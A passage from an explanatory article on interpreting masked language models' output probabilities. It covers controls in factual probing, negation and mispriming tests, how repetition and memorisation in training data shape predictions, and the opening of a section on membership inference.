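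The ratio should always appear beside the two probabilities, because answers that are already likely have less room to rise. "Rome", which starts at 0.02, could gain at most 5.6 bits. If a frame already gave "London" a probability of 0.60, naming a real Londoner could add only 0.7 bits, even if the model knew the fact perfectly. A small increase is therefore weak evidence of ignorance when the frame alone makes the right answer likely.

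The result also depends on how we remove the subject. A single mask may lead the model to expect a pronoun, while one mask for each token of the name preserves the length but reveals how long the name is. Two other methods avoid the extra masks. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) replaces the subject with a general one such as "He", "She" or "It". *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) repeats a letter such as "x" to fill as many tokens as the original subject. Since different mask patterns can give contradictory probabilities, it is worth trying at least two methods and trusting only effects that appear with both.

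### What a name gives away

Even a large effect of the subject doesn't show that the model has learned anything about the person, because "Enrico Fermi" is recognisably an Italian name. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* includes BERT-large's answers to "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", where the correct answer is Florence. The top probabilities, converted from logarithms, were about 0.17 each for "Rome" and "Florence", 0.15 for "Naples", 0.09 for "Milan" and 0.08 for "Bologna". A model could produce the same list just by recognising the name as Italian. Adolphs and colleagues suspect that names explain much of BERT's success on places of birth and death, so they consider these relations a poor test of factual knowledge.

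Invented names similar to the real one are a suitable control. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that "Enrico Ferrani", "Ennio Fermetti" and a few dozen others give "Rome" an average probability of 0.12. Of the 3.9 bits, 2.6 come from the kind of name (0.02 to 0.12) and 1.3 from this particular name (0.12 to 0.30). The invented names should have about as many tokens as the real one, and we should check that they don't belong to anyone well known.

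Saynova and colleagues tested next-word models on invented names of people, towns, bands and companies, after checking that none matched an entry in Wikidata. GPT-2 XL completed "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" with "Japan", which the name suggests. For "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" it predicted "Canada", which was also among its likely answers when the subject was "He" or "She".

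These answers were also stable across different wordings. Saynova and colleagues kept only those that ranked in the top three for at least five wordings of the same fact, and GPT-2 XL still produced 8,352 prompt-answer pairs about things that don't exist. Agreement between wordings is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned a fact.

They also examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. For the name test, they asked the model to complete prompts such as "[name] is a common name in the following country:" and looked for the original answer among the top ten tokens. For the frame test, they replaced the subject with a pronoun or a general noun. Of the 1,209 facts, 510 failed at least one test: 335 failed only the frame test, 155 only the name test, and 20 both.

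The tests show that a shortcut was available for 510 of the answers, not that those answers were guesses. A model may have learned where someone was born even if the name would have been enough to guess it. The tests also miss some shortcuts. GPT-2 XL linked the invented "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer, and neither test detected this.

### Adding "not" or a distracting word

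Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, made small changes to LAMA's sentences that should change the answer, or should leave it alone. These are BERT-large's top words for one example, converted from rounded logarithms:

| Sentence | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds can ___. | fly 0.61 | sing 0.10 | talk 0.06 |
| Birds cannot ___. | fly 0.74 | sing 0.03 | speak 0.02 |
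| Talk? Birds can ___. | talk 0.82 | fly 0.08 | speak 0.02 |

Changing "can" to "cannot" raised the probability of "fly". Adding "not" left BERT-large's top word unchanged in 45% of cases for T-REx relations in which many subjects share an answer, 54% for those in which subjects can have several answers, and 23% for one-to-one relations such as capitals.

As a check, Kassner and Schütze also replaced the subject, for example changing "Einstein" to "Newton". In most groups of facts, this changed BERT's ranking of the words more than adding "not" did, so its predictions depended more on the subject than on "not".

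The result counts less against the model than it seems to, because training rewards likely text rather than true statements. People tend to deny what a reader might otherwise expect, so they mention birds that cannot fly more often than they mention that birds cannot photosynthesise. "Fly" may therefore be a good prediction of the next word in "Birds cannot ___", even though the completed sentence is false of most birds. This means a high peak can't be read as the model's confidence that the sentence is true.

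Kassner and Schütze thought that BERT might handle negation badly because its training text contains too little of it. But when they trained BERT from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of sentences like "x is good" and "x is not bad", it correctly completed 90% of the sentences it had trained on and only 20% of new ones that followed from the same rules. After further training to label sentences true or false, it labeled every new one correctly. A shortage of the word "not" therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the artificial language had only 200 subjects and 20 adjectives, so the result is only slight evidence about ordinary text.

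The scoring of negated sentences also has a weakness. Under the scoring described in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), the model should predict any token except the original answer, so a nonsensical answer passes. When "not" came before a birth date, BERT-large repeated its top answer in only 0.3% of cases, but Kassner and Schütze found that its new answers often made no sense.

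The third sentence in the table is an example of mispriming, which puts a misleading word and a question mark in front of the sentence. Kassner and Schütze tested this only on facts that BERT-large had got right. The table shows how many of those answers then became wrong.

| Word in front | Birthplaces | T-REx, shared answers |
|---|---|---|
| A random word | 11.7% | 22.1% |
| The right answer for another subject | 44.7% | 48.3% |
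| A wrong answer that BERT had ranked high | 99.5% | 59.9% |
| The same, with 20 short sentences in between | 98.4% | 41.2% |

For "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ___", BERT gave "Moscow" a probability of 0.30 and "Kiev" 0.20. When "Kiev?" was added in front, "Kiev" rose to almost 1 and "Moscow" fell to 0.002. Copying the word is a sensible way to predict text, since a passage that begins with "Kiev?" will probably mention Kiev again. But BERT lost nearly all the birthplaces this way, which shows that the names had provided little evidence. A well-supported answer should be harder to displace, as "religious" was in "Secular? Quran is a ___ text."

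Adding "Kiev?" changes several things at once, such as making the prompt open with an unusual question. *Guilt by Association* (2026), which applies a similar test to text generators, controls for this by replacing the distracting word with a more general one. It compares what the model writes about food after a prompt that mentions koalas and after the same prompt with "animals" instead. For Alexine's birthplace, the matching control would begin with "City?", and only a rise in the probability of "Kiev" beyond what "City?" produces would count as the effect of the word "Kiev".

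### Rewording the sentence

Changing the wording of a frame can change the top answer even when the fact stays the same. Researchers have used this to search for wordings that raise LAMA scores, and Cao and colleagues looked at what the search had found:

| Relation | LAMA's wording | Correct | Higher-scoring wording | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | x is y citizen | 0% | x returned to y | 43.6% |
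| Place of work | x used to work in y | 11.0% | x was born in y | 40.3% |
| Kind of thing | x is a y | 30.2% | x is a small y | 52.6% |

The best-scoring wording for place of work is about place of birth. It scores well because its distribution with the subject masked resembles the mix of right answers in LAMA. Cao and colleagues measured the mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same. With this wording, the divergence for place of work fell from 19.07 to 2.21. Across all relations, handwritten wordings had a precision of 30.4% and a divergence of 12.27, compared with 40.4% and 10.27 for wordings found by automatic search. An optimised prompt can therefore score well by matching the mix of answers in the test, without making better use of the subject.

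Some of the gain is legitimate, though, because one badly worded prompt can make a model score badly on a whole relation even if it has learned the facts. In "x is y citizen", y should be an adjective like "French", but the accepted answer is "France", which would explain the score of exactly zero. Adolphs and colleagues noticed the same problem with religion. LAMA's sentence ends "is affiliated with the ___ religion", where "Christian" fits, but the accepted answer is "Christianity".

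Next-word models show the same sensitivity. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested a small model, BLOOMZ, on LAMA. The right answer was among its top three 20% of the time with LAMA's frames and 46% of the time with questions such as "Where was x born?" For BLOOM, the same model before instruction training, the figures were 4% and 5%. But both models got about 26% when filling the gap in the original Wikipedia sentences, so the extra training probably taught BLOOMZ to answer questions without teaching it new facts.

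#### Examples in the prompt

Another way to clarify a frame is to put completed examples in front of it. With ten examples about similar subjects, Adolphs and colleagues raised BERT-large's T-REx score from 32.5% to 44.8%. They infer that models have learned more facts than LAMA reveals. Cao and colleagues also used ten examples, and their score rose from 30.4% to 36.2%, but they attribute the gain to the examples indicating what type of word is needed, not which word is correct. When they ranked the right answer only among words of its own type, such as cities among cities, its position improved in 33% of cases, got worse in 31% and stayed the same in the rest.

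Cao and colleagues excluded any example with the same answer as the test sentence, but Adolphs and colleagues apparently did not, as the earlier example of Nantmor and Rodmarton shows. Some of their larger gain may therefore come from the model copying answers from the examples.

Background text helped for a similar reason. When Cao and colleagues added a paragraph from Wikipedia, precision rose from 34.8% to 64.1% if the paragraph contained the answer, and fell from 25.4% to 23.3% if it didn't.

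The best way to test a single fact is to write several wordings with the same meaning before looking at any results, then repeat the masked-subject comparison with each. If "Rome" gains several bits in every wording, the result doesn't depend on one particular wording. The invented names are still necessary, because they can also give answers that are consistent across wordings.

### Comparing two sentences that differ in one word

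We can also replace the subject with another subject instead of a mask. When we compare the predictions for the two sentences, the frame's shared effect largely cancels out. Google PAIR's *What Have Language Models Learned?*, a 2021 interactive web page by Adam Pearce, lets readers do this with a version of BERT-large. It plots each word's likelihood in one sentence against its likelihood in the other, so the words that the change affected lie far from the diagonal.

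The page's source code (Google, 2021) contains the exact sentences, including the pair "In New York, they like to buy ___." and "In Texas, they like to buy ___." BERT associated oil, cotton and land more with Texas, and pictures and perfume more with New York. We can measure such a difference with the same ratio as before. If "cattle" had probability 0.04 for Texas and 0.005 for New York (invented numbers), the difference would be 3 bits in favour of Texas. A change from 0.00001 to 0.00008 is also 3 bits, so a list of the largest ratios should leave out words that are very unlikely in both sentences.

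Other pairs compared names. For "was born in the year of ___", BERT predicted later years for Lauren than for Elsie. For "worked as a ___", it associated Jim more with "salesman", "carpenter" and "mechanic", and Jane more with "nurse" and "secretary". Pearce notes that these differences match reality, since Elsies tend to be older and more women than men hold the jobs that BERT linked with women's names.

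The probabilities themselves were less realistic. "1800", "1900" and "2000" were among the top predictions for birth years, although people aren't more likely to be born at the turn of a century. Round years are just more common in books and Wikipedia. A single curve with a peak at 1900 would be weak evidence of when Elsie was born, but comparing it with Lauren's curve still shows a sensible difference.

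The names Jim and Jane differ in gender, but also in how common they are and in which famous people have them. Testing twenty pairs of names would show whether gender or something peculiar to one pair caused the difference in the model's predictions.

A model called Zari gives stronger evidence that such differences come from specific patterns in the training text. Its developers trained a version of BERT on extra sentences with gendered nouns swapped, so that "The lady doth protest too much" also appeared as "The gentleman doth protest too much". Zari gave "he" and "she" equal probabilities for both doctors and nurses. The developers hadn't swapped names, and the link between men's names and doctors weakened only slightly.

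The page also shows a limit of these comparisons, using the sentence "In 1908, he was employed as a ___" and versions that replace "he" with "she" or "1908" with "2018". BERT's predictions for "he" and "she" differed less in the 2018 sentences, but the difference shrank by about the same amount for every job. Real changes varied much more between jobs, and accounting went from mostly men to mostly women. BERT seems to have learned that gender mattered less to employment in later years, but not how each occupation changed. Pearce suggests that the training data, the model's size or the crudeness of the method could be responsible. BERT also came out in 2018, so it can have read little about that year.

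### How newer tests respond

*BEAR* (2024), by Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, responds most directly to the problem of lopsided answers. It introduced the set of facts behind the calibration results on Wikidata. According to Kissling and colleagues, BEAR balances the answers, avoids obscure facts and accepts answers of several tokens. With balanced answers, a model can gain little by always choosing London. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) adds that BEAR works for both masked and next-word models, whereas the original LAMA method does not suit models like GPT.

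Masked models still score low on BEAR. ModernBERT-large got 22.0%, compared with 62.2% for Llama 3.1, a next-word model with 8 billion parameters. Size probably explains most of the difference, because GPT-2 medium, a next-word model about as large as BERT-large, got a similar score (18.4%, compared with 19.3% for BERT-large).

*Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) lists LAMA-UHN, a version of LAMA without the facts that can be guessed from a name, and newer datasets such as DLAMA and GeoMLAMA, which spread their facts more evenly across regions and cultures.

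To look for signs of recall inside GPT-2 XL, Saynova and colleagues disrupted the model's representation of the subject, restored it piece by piece and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. For facts the model had probably memorised, the middle layers at the subject's last token mattered most. For answers based on a name or a frame, no position stood out. A small classifier used these measurements to distinguish recall, shortcuts, guesses and ordinary text with 72% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. But when the measurements were averaged, a mixture in which only a third of the answers were recalled looked much like pure recall.

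The cleanest test would be to remove a fact from the training text and retrain the model. If the model still predicted "Rome" for Fermi, the answer must have come from the name, the frame or other facts. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) uses this approach to test whether models transfer facts from one language to another, and notes that earlier collections such as LAMA don't organise their facts for removal. Retraining is expensive, so most studies will keep relying on controls like masked subjects and invented names.

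The main results for current masked models still don't include the name control. Saynova and colleagues tested only next-word models and left encoders to future work. Balancing the answers doesn't solve this, because a name can point to the right country even when the countries are evenly represented. Some of ModernBERT-large's 22% may therefore be correct guesses based on names.

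## How repetition in the training data changes the probabilities

The distribution that minimises the loss depends only on the proportions of the words that filled a context's blank, however often that context occurred. A sharp peak therefore isn't necessarily a sign that a model saw the sentence many times in training, though people often take it as one. Repetition still affects real models because they have limited capacity and learn from a finite sample of text.

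### Why the count drops out

In the earlier example, a context occurred ten times, with "sick" in the blank seven times, "hairy" twice and "old" once. Suppose another context occurs 10,000 times, and the same words fill its blank 7,000, 2,000 and 1,000 times. If the model gives the three words the same probabilities in both contexts, the second context adds 1,000 times as much to the total loss as the first. Multiplying a function by 1,000 doesn't change where its lowest point is, so the best output for both contexts is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

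Repeating only one completed sentence changes the probabilities. If "sick" fills the blank 7 times out of 10, and 90 more web pages then repeat "my dog is sick", it fills the blank 97 times out of 100, and its best probability rises from 0.7 to 0.97. This peak depends on the proportions, so 9,700 occurrences out of 10,000 would produce the same one.

Researchers use this principle to build artificial languages in which they know the right distribution. *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking* (2022) describes generating sentences from a small grammar, masking each position and pooling the words that fill identical contexts. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, used a grammar of 2.5 million rules derived from a collection of books. For each masked position, they calculated

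p(word | rest of sentence) = Σ p(word | category) × p(category | rest of sentence),

where the sum runs over the grammatical categories that could fill the gap. They kept duplicates among their 7.5 million training sentences, because removing them would have changed the proportions and therefore the distribution to be learned. How close the trained models came to the lowest possible loss depended strongly on their design and training task.

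Exposure can still change the curve in four ways:

| Route | When it applies | Predicted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete learning | The network has had little training on the context | A slope led by common words, which moves towards the ideal curve with more training |
| Limited capacity | The text has more facts than the network can store | Peaks for frequent facts, and an average over similar subjects for rare ones |
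| Memorisation | The network sees the same passage again and again | A peak on the original word, even where other words fit |
| Generalisation | The context matches a pattern learned elsewhere | A peak without any exposure, on a right or a wrong word |

The first two follow from the weight of each context in the loss. A context that occurs 10,000 times has 1,000 times the weight of one that occurs ten times, so training tends to fit it sooner, and a network that can't fit both will fit the rare one less well.

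Memorisation works differently because a long context usually occurs only once, so only one word has ever filled its blank. The model then minimises its loss on the training text by giving that word a probability of 1, even if the writer could easily have chosen another. Suppose the true proportions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 1.16 bits. After one occurrence, the observed proportions always have an entropy of 0 bits, and after two they average 0.46 bits. Rare contexts therefore have sharper observed distributions than common ones, the opposite of what the usual reading of a peak suggests. Training on the same text 40 times, as was done with BERT, gives the network more chances to fit these occurrences but adds no new ones.

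### From word frequencies to longer patterns

The clearest records of incomplete learning come from next-word models. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five models with 124 million parameters and saved each one 222 times. After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. The sampling temperature was 0.3, which favours the most probable tokens, so the models' underlying probabilities were more spread out than this output suggests. Their predictions were closest to individual word frequencies at about step 1,000, and then to the frequencies of two-, three-, four- and five-word sequences in turn.

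Chang and colleagues also followed the probabilities of a million individual tokens in text that the models hadn't trained on. The models learned frequent tokens earlier and ended up giving them higher probabilities, which also varied less from run to run. These findings don't isolate the effect of repetition, because common words such as "of" are also easier to predict from their surroundings.

The same progression appears in models of very different sizes and designs. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen examined more than 1,400 saved versions of next-word models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025). They tried to predict each model's log-probabilities from three numbers: the word's frequency, its probability given the four words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context.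 Early in training, when word frequency had its strongest influence, the three numbers explained up to 98% of the variation. That share then fell, but after the first training steps it stayed above half even in the largest models.

Small models' predictions stayed closer to word frequencies than large models' did, and Michaelov and colleagues suggest that limited capacity may be the reason. Even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than the five-word sequences alone would justify. A small model may therefore give common words too much probability because it has learned too little about the context.

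BERT's output layer adds a fixed number to each token's score, and these numbers can store word frequencies. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) shows that the numbers are related to how often each word occurs in the training text. The context then raises or lowers each score from that starting point.

#### When a common word beats the right one

This starting point can determine which of two forms of the same verb a model prefers. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, trained BERT from scratch on English Wikipedia so they could count every verb form and subject-verb pair. They then masked verbs and checked whether BERT gave the singular or the plural form a higher score. Many of the test sentences were grammatical but meaningless, such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers ___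 a damaging effect", which left the subject as the only clue to the correct form.

On these sentences, BERT chose the wrong verb form 15.6% of the time when the subject and verb had occurred together in training, and 17.6% of the time when they never had. Seeing the pair in training therefore made little difference, and the relative frequency of the two verb forms mattered much more. BERT was wrong 2.2% of the time when the right form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5% of the time when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common as the right one.

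A ratio of probabilities shows why:

p(combats | sentence) / p(combat | sentence) = [p(combats) / p(combat)] × [p(sentence | combats) / p(sentence | combat)].

"Combat", which is also a noun, occurred 102 times as often as "combats". The sentence must therefore favour "combats" by more than 102 to 1, or 6.7 bits, to make it the more probable form. A perfect model would give "combats" the higher probability when the subject is singular, because a singular subject almost completely rules out "combat" as the verb. But a model that has only weakly learned that "combats" is singular will still favour "combat".

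A model that ignored the subject would always choose the more common form, and would have got every sentence in the 62.5% group wrong. BERT used the subject, but often gave it too little weight. To test whether frequency was the cause, Wei and colleagues changed the frequencies of verb forms in the training text and trained new models. Both a form's own frequency and its frequency relative to the other form affected the predictions. Errors on rare verbs occurred largely because the models hadn't learned which form was singular, but that didn't explain why they tended to choose the wrong form when it was much more common than the correct one.

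### Invented facts with exact counts

In natural text, it is hard to separate the effect of repetition from everything else that helps a model learn a fact. In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) avoided this problem by training BERT on facts about invented entities. In one experiment, they made 800,000 random facts. The first 8,000 occurred once each, the next 8,000 twice, and so on up to 100 times, for a total of about 40 million sentences.

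After training, the researchers masked the last item of each fact. Accuracy was about 0.8 for facts that had occurred 100 times and close to 0 for those that had occurred fewer than 15 times. With 125,000 possible entities, lucky guesses can't have contributed much. But the researchers used a tiny, single-layer BERT so that it couldn't store everything. The thresholds of 15 and 100 apply to that network and that set of facts, and there is no reason to expect them in the full-size BERT.

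A second experiment shows that how often a fact occurs isn't enough to predict whether a model learns it. Entities belonged to groups of 250, and members of a group shared attributes, much as many primates eat fruit. Each fact occurred only once, yet the model learned all the facts that fitted this pattern and about 80% of the exceptions, which were far fewer. When Kassner and colleagues included each exception ten times, accuracy on the exceptions became perfect, but accuracy on the group facts fell to about 90%. They interpret this as competition for limited capacity.

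These results are accuracies, and the probability curves behind them could have had quite different shapes. In the group experiment, each relevant set had ten attributes and an entity received each one with a probability of one half, so a typical prompt had about five right answers. If each occurred once, the ideal curve would be level at 0.2 across the five tokens, and a model with that curve would still get a perfect score. If an exception that occurred ten times were added, its ideal probability would be 10/15, or 0.67, and the other five would fall to 0.07 each. Repetition would create this peak only because it changed the proportions.

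#### Peaks without any exposure

Kassner and colleagues also tested whether a larger BERT could infer facts that were missing from its training text. In one experiment, half of the relations were symmetric, like marriage, so if x had the relation to y, then y had it to x. BERT got 98% of the missing reversed facts right.

BERT also reversed almost every tested fact from the other half of the relations, although nothing in the training text supported this. Adding clearly non-symmetric relations hardly helped. BERT learned the added facts but treated only about 15% of the held-out cases as non-symmetric. A strong pattern can therefore lead to a false answer that never occurred in training. Combining two facts to reach a third was much harder. BERT got 0.01% correct until the researchers added groups of similar entities, which raised the best result to 76%.

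In ordinary text, these explanations are hard to separate. BERT and RoBERTa usually complete "is the capital of" statements correctly in both directions, but they may have inferred one direction from the other or seen both in training. The researchers found both phrasings on Google, with 54,800 results for "jakarta is the capital of indonesia" and 1,290 for "indonesia's capital is jakarta".

### Estimating the effect of counts in real text

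Training a new BERT for every change in the counts would be expensive. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimated the effects from existing models instead, using counts from Wikipedia and the book collection on which BERT was trained. They considered three kinds of repetition:

- **Exact sentence:** the completed sentence occurs in the training text.
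- **Frame and answer:** the answer is the one that occurs most often with the frame, whatever the subject.
- **Subject and answer:** the answer is the one that most often shares a sentence with the subject, whatever the frame.

The estimates rely on matching, which compares cases that are as similar as possible apart from the kind of repetition being tested. For example, "Safari" shares a sentence with "Apple" 269 times and with "Google" 256 times. The researchers kept the subject and frame fixed and compared how often a model chose the most common partner with how often it chose the second most common. They also included frames that should have a different answer, such as "Safari was sold to ___", to see whether the model would still choose "Apple".

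One way to test whether seeing an exact sentence in training affects a model's prediction is to keep the fact and change the wording. "Edmonton is the capital city of Alberta" occurs in the training text, but "Alberta, which has the capital city Edmonton" doesn't. The model predicted "Alberta" in both sentences, so this pair shows no effect from having seen the exact sentence.

The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points. The last row is for an imaginary model that always gives the right answer.

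| Model | Exact sentence | Frame and answer | Subject and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| 25 MultiBERTs, average | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |
| Always right | 1.62 | 0 | 0.23 |

By this estimate, BERT-base is 18.54 points more likely to choose an answer because it is the subject's most common partner. The effect of the exact sentence is small, especially since a model that was always right would score 1.62. BERT-base's frame effect of 12.42 points is well outside the range for untrained networks with random weights, which was about −3.5 to 3.6 points.

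Calling these effects causal requires assuming that there is no hidden confounder, an unmeasured factor that affects both the counts and the model's answers. The data can't confirm this. A person's name could be such a factor. Enrico Fermi's Italian name goes together with frequent mentions of Italy, and a model could use the name to predict "Italy" without having learned from those mentions. Comparing "Italy" with a runner-up for the same subject wouldn't remove this problem. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and leave to future work a sensitivity analysis, which would estimate how much a hidden confounder could change the results.

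The averages also hide large differences between relations. For the MultiBERTs, the effect of the subject and answer occurring together was 57.6 points for capitals but only 1.9 for places of birth. A weak effect can mean the model never learned the facts, which would fit BERT's poor results on birthplaces in the earlier tests.

#### The same text, a different result

Elazar and colleagues trained their own RoBERTa because the original's training text isn't public. They used the same text as for BERT, so the counts were the same, but the order of the two larger effects reversed, with the frame mattering most and the subject much less. The same number of occurrences can therefore affect two models differently. The researchers suspect the order reversed because BERT had a second training task involving pairs of sentences, which RoBERTa lacks.

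They also saved the model after each of 83 passes through the text. The exact-sentence effect stayed around zero for the first 30 passes and then slowly rose to 5.39 points, while accuracy on LAMA's facts fluctuated around 22% throughout. The later passes therefore made the model depend more on exact wording without clearly increasing the number of facts it got right.

Like the accuracies for invented facts, all these effects measure which answer ranked first, here among a limited list of candidates. If a word ranks first 18.54 percentage points more often, its probability hasn't necessarily risen by 0.1854.

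### How memorised idioms reach a high probability

Idioms come closer to showing how memorisation changes a probability distribution. Many words could follow "crying over spilt" if the phrase were literal, so a model that predicts "milk" has probably memorised it. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2023) collected idioms of at least four words and removed those whose last word was easy to guess from part of the phrase, which left 814. They counted an idiom as memorised if the model completed it correctly, which BERT-base did for 28% of them and BERT-large for 37%.

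They then applied the model's output step to the numbers each layer produced, which gave a ranked curve for each layer. For memorised idioms, the early layers moved the right word from a rank in the thousands to near the top, while its probability stayed close to zero. The later layers then raised its probability steeply, to more than 0.6 on average. For other idioms and short Wikipedia passages, the model's top word reached a probability of only about 0.2, and the two stages were less distinct.

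In an experiment on GPT-2 medium, a next-word model, setting parts of the early layers to zero often changed the predicted word. Doing the same in the upper layers rarely changed the word but lowered its probability. This suggests that the layers that select a memorised word are largely separate from those that determine how probable it is.

The difference between 0.6 and 0.2 doesn't reflect memorisation alone. Haviv and colleagues sorted the idioms by whether the model completed them correctly, and even a model that had memorised nothing would usually give its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. They also didn't count how often each idiom occurred in training. Because "milk" nearly always follows "crying over spilt", the ideal distribution has a sharp peak at "milk" whether the idiom occurs ten times in the training data or 10,000, though more repetition may help a model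 learn it.

The curve for facts ended differently. GPT-2 medium correctly completed 786 facts from a set without easily guessed names. Their probabilities also rose in two stages, to 0.62, but then fell to 0.21 in the last two layers. When the researchers checked 100 of the prompts by hand, 82 had more than one correct continuation among the top five tokens. A model can therefore recall a fact and still end with a gentle slope, because other continuations are also correct.

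Simple classifiers detected memorised predictions better when they used the ranks and probabilities from all layers than when they used only the final output. With all layers, they separated memorised predictions from the others with 77% to 85% accuracy.

### Memorised passages on a source of known entropy

To show that a peak is too sharp, we need to know how sharp it should be. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, generated text from a source with 1,024 possible tokens, where the probabilities for each token depend only on the token before it. These fixed probabilities determine the source's entropy, and no model can have an average loss below that entropy on new text.

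They trained next-word models on two million tokens from each source, making about 65 passes through the data. The next table converts the models' losses into the geometric mean probability of the correct token.

| Source | Best possible on new text | Training passages | New passages | New passages, after training on 70 times as much text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most predictable | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.017 | 0.19 |
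| Intermediate | 0.0066 | 0.74 | 0.00004 | 0.0062 |
| Least predictable | 0.0011 | 0.44 | 0.000004 | 0.0010 |

On training passages from the intermediate source, the model gave the correct token a typical probability of 0.74, when the source justified only 0.0066, because it had learned to recognise the passages. A single preceding token occurred about 2,000 times on average and was followed by many different tokens, but the longer passage before each token was practically unique, and the same continuation followed it in all 65 repetitions. The models could also exactly reproduce between 40% and 69% of 50-token stretches from the training text, but none from new text.

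On new passages from the two less predictable sources, the models assigned the correct tokens probabilities far below 0.00098, which is what each of the 1,024 tokens would get if all were equally likely. They must have concentrated their probability on wrong tokens. Memorisation can therefore produce misplaced confidence on text that the model has never seen. With 70 times as much training text and little repetition, this effect almost disappeared, and the probabilities came close to the best possible.

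The text in this experiment was artificial and the models predicted only the next token, so its numbers don't transfer to BERT, but a masked model can go through the same change. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports on masked diffusion models trained on small amounts of text, with each character as a token. At first their loss fell on both training and new text. Later they began to copy training text, and the loss on new text rose. The number of steps before copying began grew in proportion to the amount of training text, which suggests that copying starts after roughly the same number of passes through the text. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extended the usual definition of memorisation to any pattern of masks.

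Once a model has memorised a passage, further repetition can have little effect. *Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a passage's continuation a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced. Among passages classed as memorised, the average overlap rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 as the repetition count went from 0 to 60. But the study had selected these passages for their high overlap, so any rise was almost certain to be small.

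#### Random replacements and rare words

Shin and Kim mainly studied the effect of replacing some input tokens with random ones during training. Replacing 15% of tokens reduced the late rise in loss on new text by about 60% for the two less predictable sources. Yet the models reproduced even more of their training text exactly, up to 90% of the stretches for the most predictable source. A model that predicts new text better has therefore not necessarily memorised less.

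Their analysis also reveals an exception to the argument that counts don't affect the ideal curve. If a visible token might be a random replacement, the best prediction from that token is

α × (true distribution after the token) + (1 − α) × (overall word frequencies),

where α is the chance that the token is genuine. Replacements are equally likely to be any token in the vocabulary, so a rare token is more likely than a common one to be a replacement.

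BERT's training also replaces 1.5% of all tokens with random ones. With 30,522 vocabulary entries, each token appears as a random replacement about 0.49 times per million positions. A token that occurs once per million positions in the original text remains visible about 0.87 times per million, because BERT masks or replaces the rest. About 36% of its visible appearances are therefore random, compared with less than 0.1% for a token that occurs once per thousand positions. By this formula, predictions that depend on a rare word should be smoother. The effect in BERT is probably much smaller than these figures suggest, since random replacements are usually easy to recognize from the surrounding words, as in "my dog is apple".

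### Encoders that allow exact counts

The most direct test of whether repetition sharpens a peak would be to vary how often a context appears in natural text, keep the proportions of the words that fill it the same, and compare the resulting curves. None of these studies did this, and it requires a masked model whose training text is available.

The RoBERTa from Elazar and colleagues is a good candidate because they released its saved versions from every pass. But its training text includes the book collection, which Wei and colleagues described in 2021 as not publicly available. They therefore trained their own BERT on Wikipedia alone, and it performed comparably to the original on standard tests.

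Such a test could use short, formulaic contexts, since longer ones rarely recur. For example, we could compare contexts that each occur about 100 times in the training data with contexts that each occur about 10,000 times. In both groups, one word should fill the blank 70% of the time, the other words should be similarly distributed, and the sentences should otherwise be as similar as possible. If the top probability is near 0.7 for both groups, the extra repetition has made little difference. If it is 0.4 for the less frequent group, the model probably hasn't fully learned the distribution for those contexts. We would have to count how often the words on both sides of the blank occur together, because a masked model uses both sides.

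## Inferring from the probabilities whether a text was in the training data

Repetition in the training data can raise a word's probability, so a high probability may be a sign that a text was in that data. A membership inference test is a way to infer whether a particular text was included, using only the model's outputs. A hospital could run one before releasing a model, to see whether outsiders could tell which patients' notes the model had been trained on.

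The reverse inference is harder because a word's probability also depends on how predictable the word is. Thousands of medical notes contain "The patient went home in stable condition", so a model that has read many notes will predict "condition" in a note it has never seen. In "The patient lives with eleven ferrets", the word "ferrets" will stay improbable even if the model has trained on that very note. Here is the problem in invented numbers:

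| Hidden word | Note in the training data? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| condition | Yes | 0.96 |
| condition | No | 0.95 |
| ferrets | Yes | 0.02 |
| ferrets | No | 0.001 |

Training made "ferrets" 20 times as likely, but it was still far less likely than "condition" in a note the model had not seen. Any probability cut-off low enough to flag the training note about ferrets will also flag nearly every routine note, including those the model never saw.

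### True positives, false positives and AUC

A membership test scores each text and flags every text that scores above some cut-off. Texts from the training data are members, and all others are non-members. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates.

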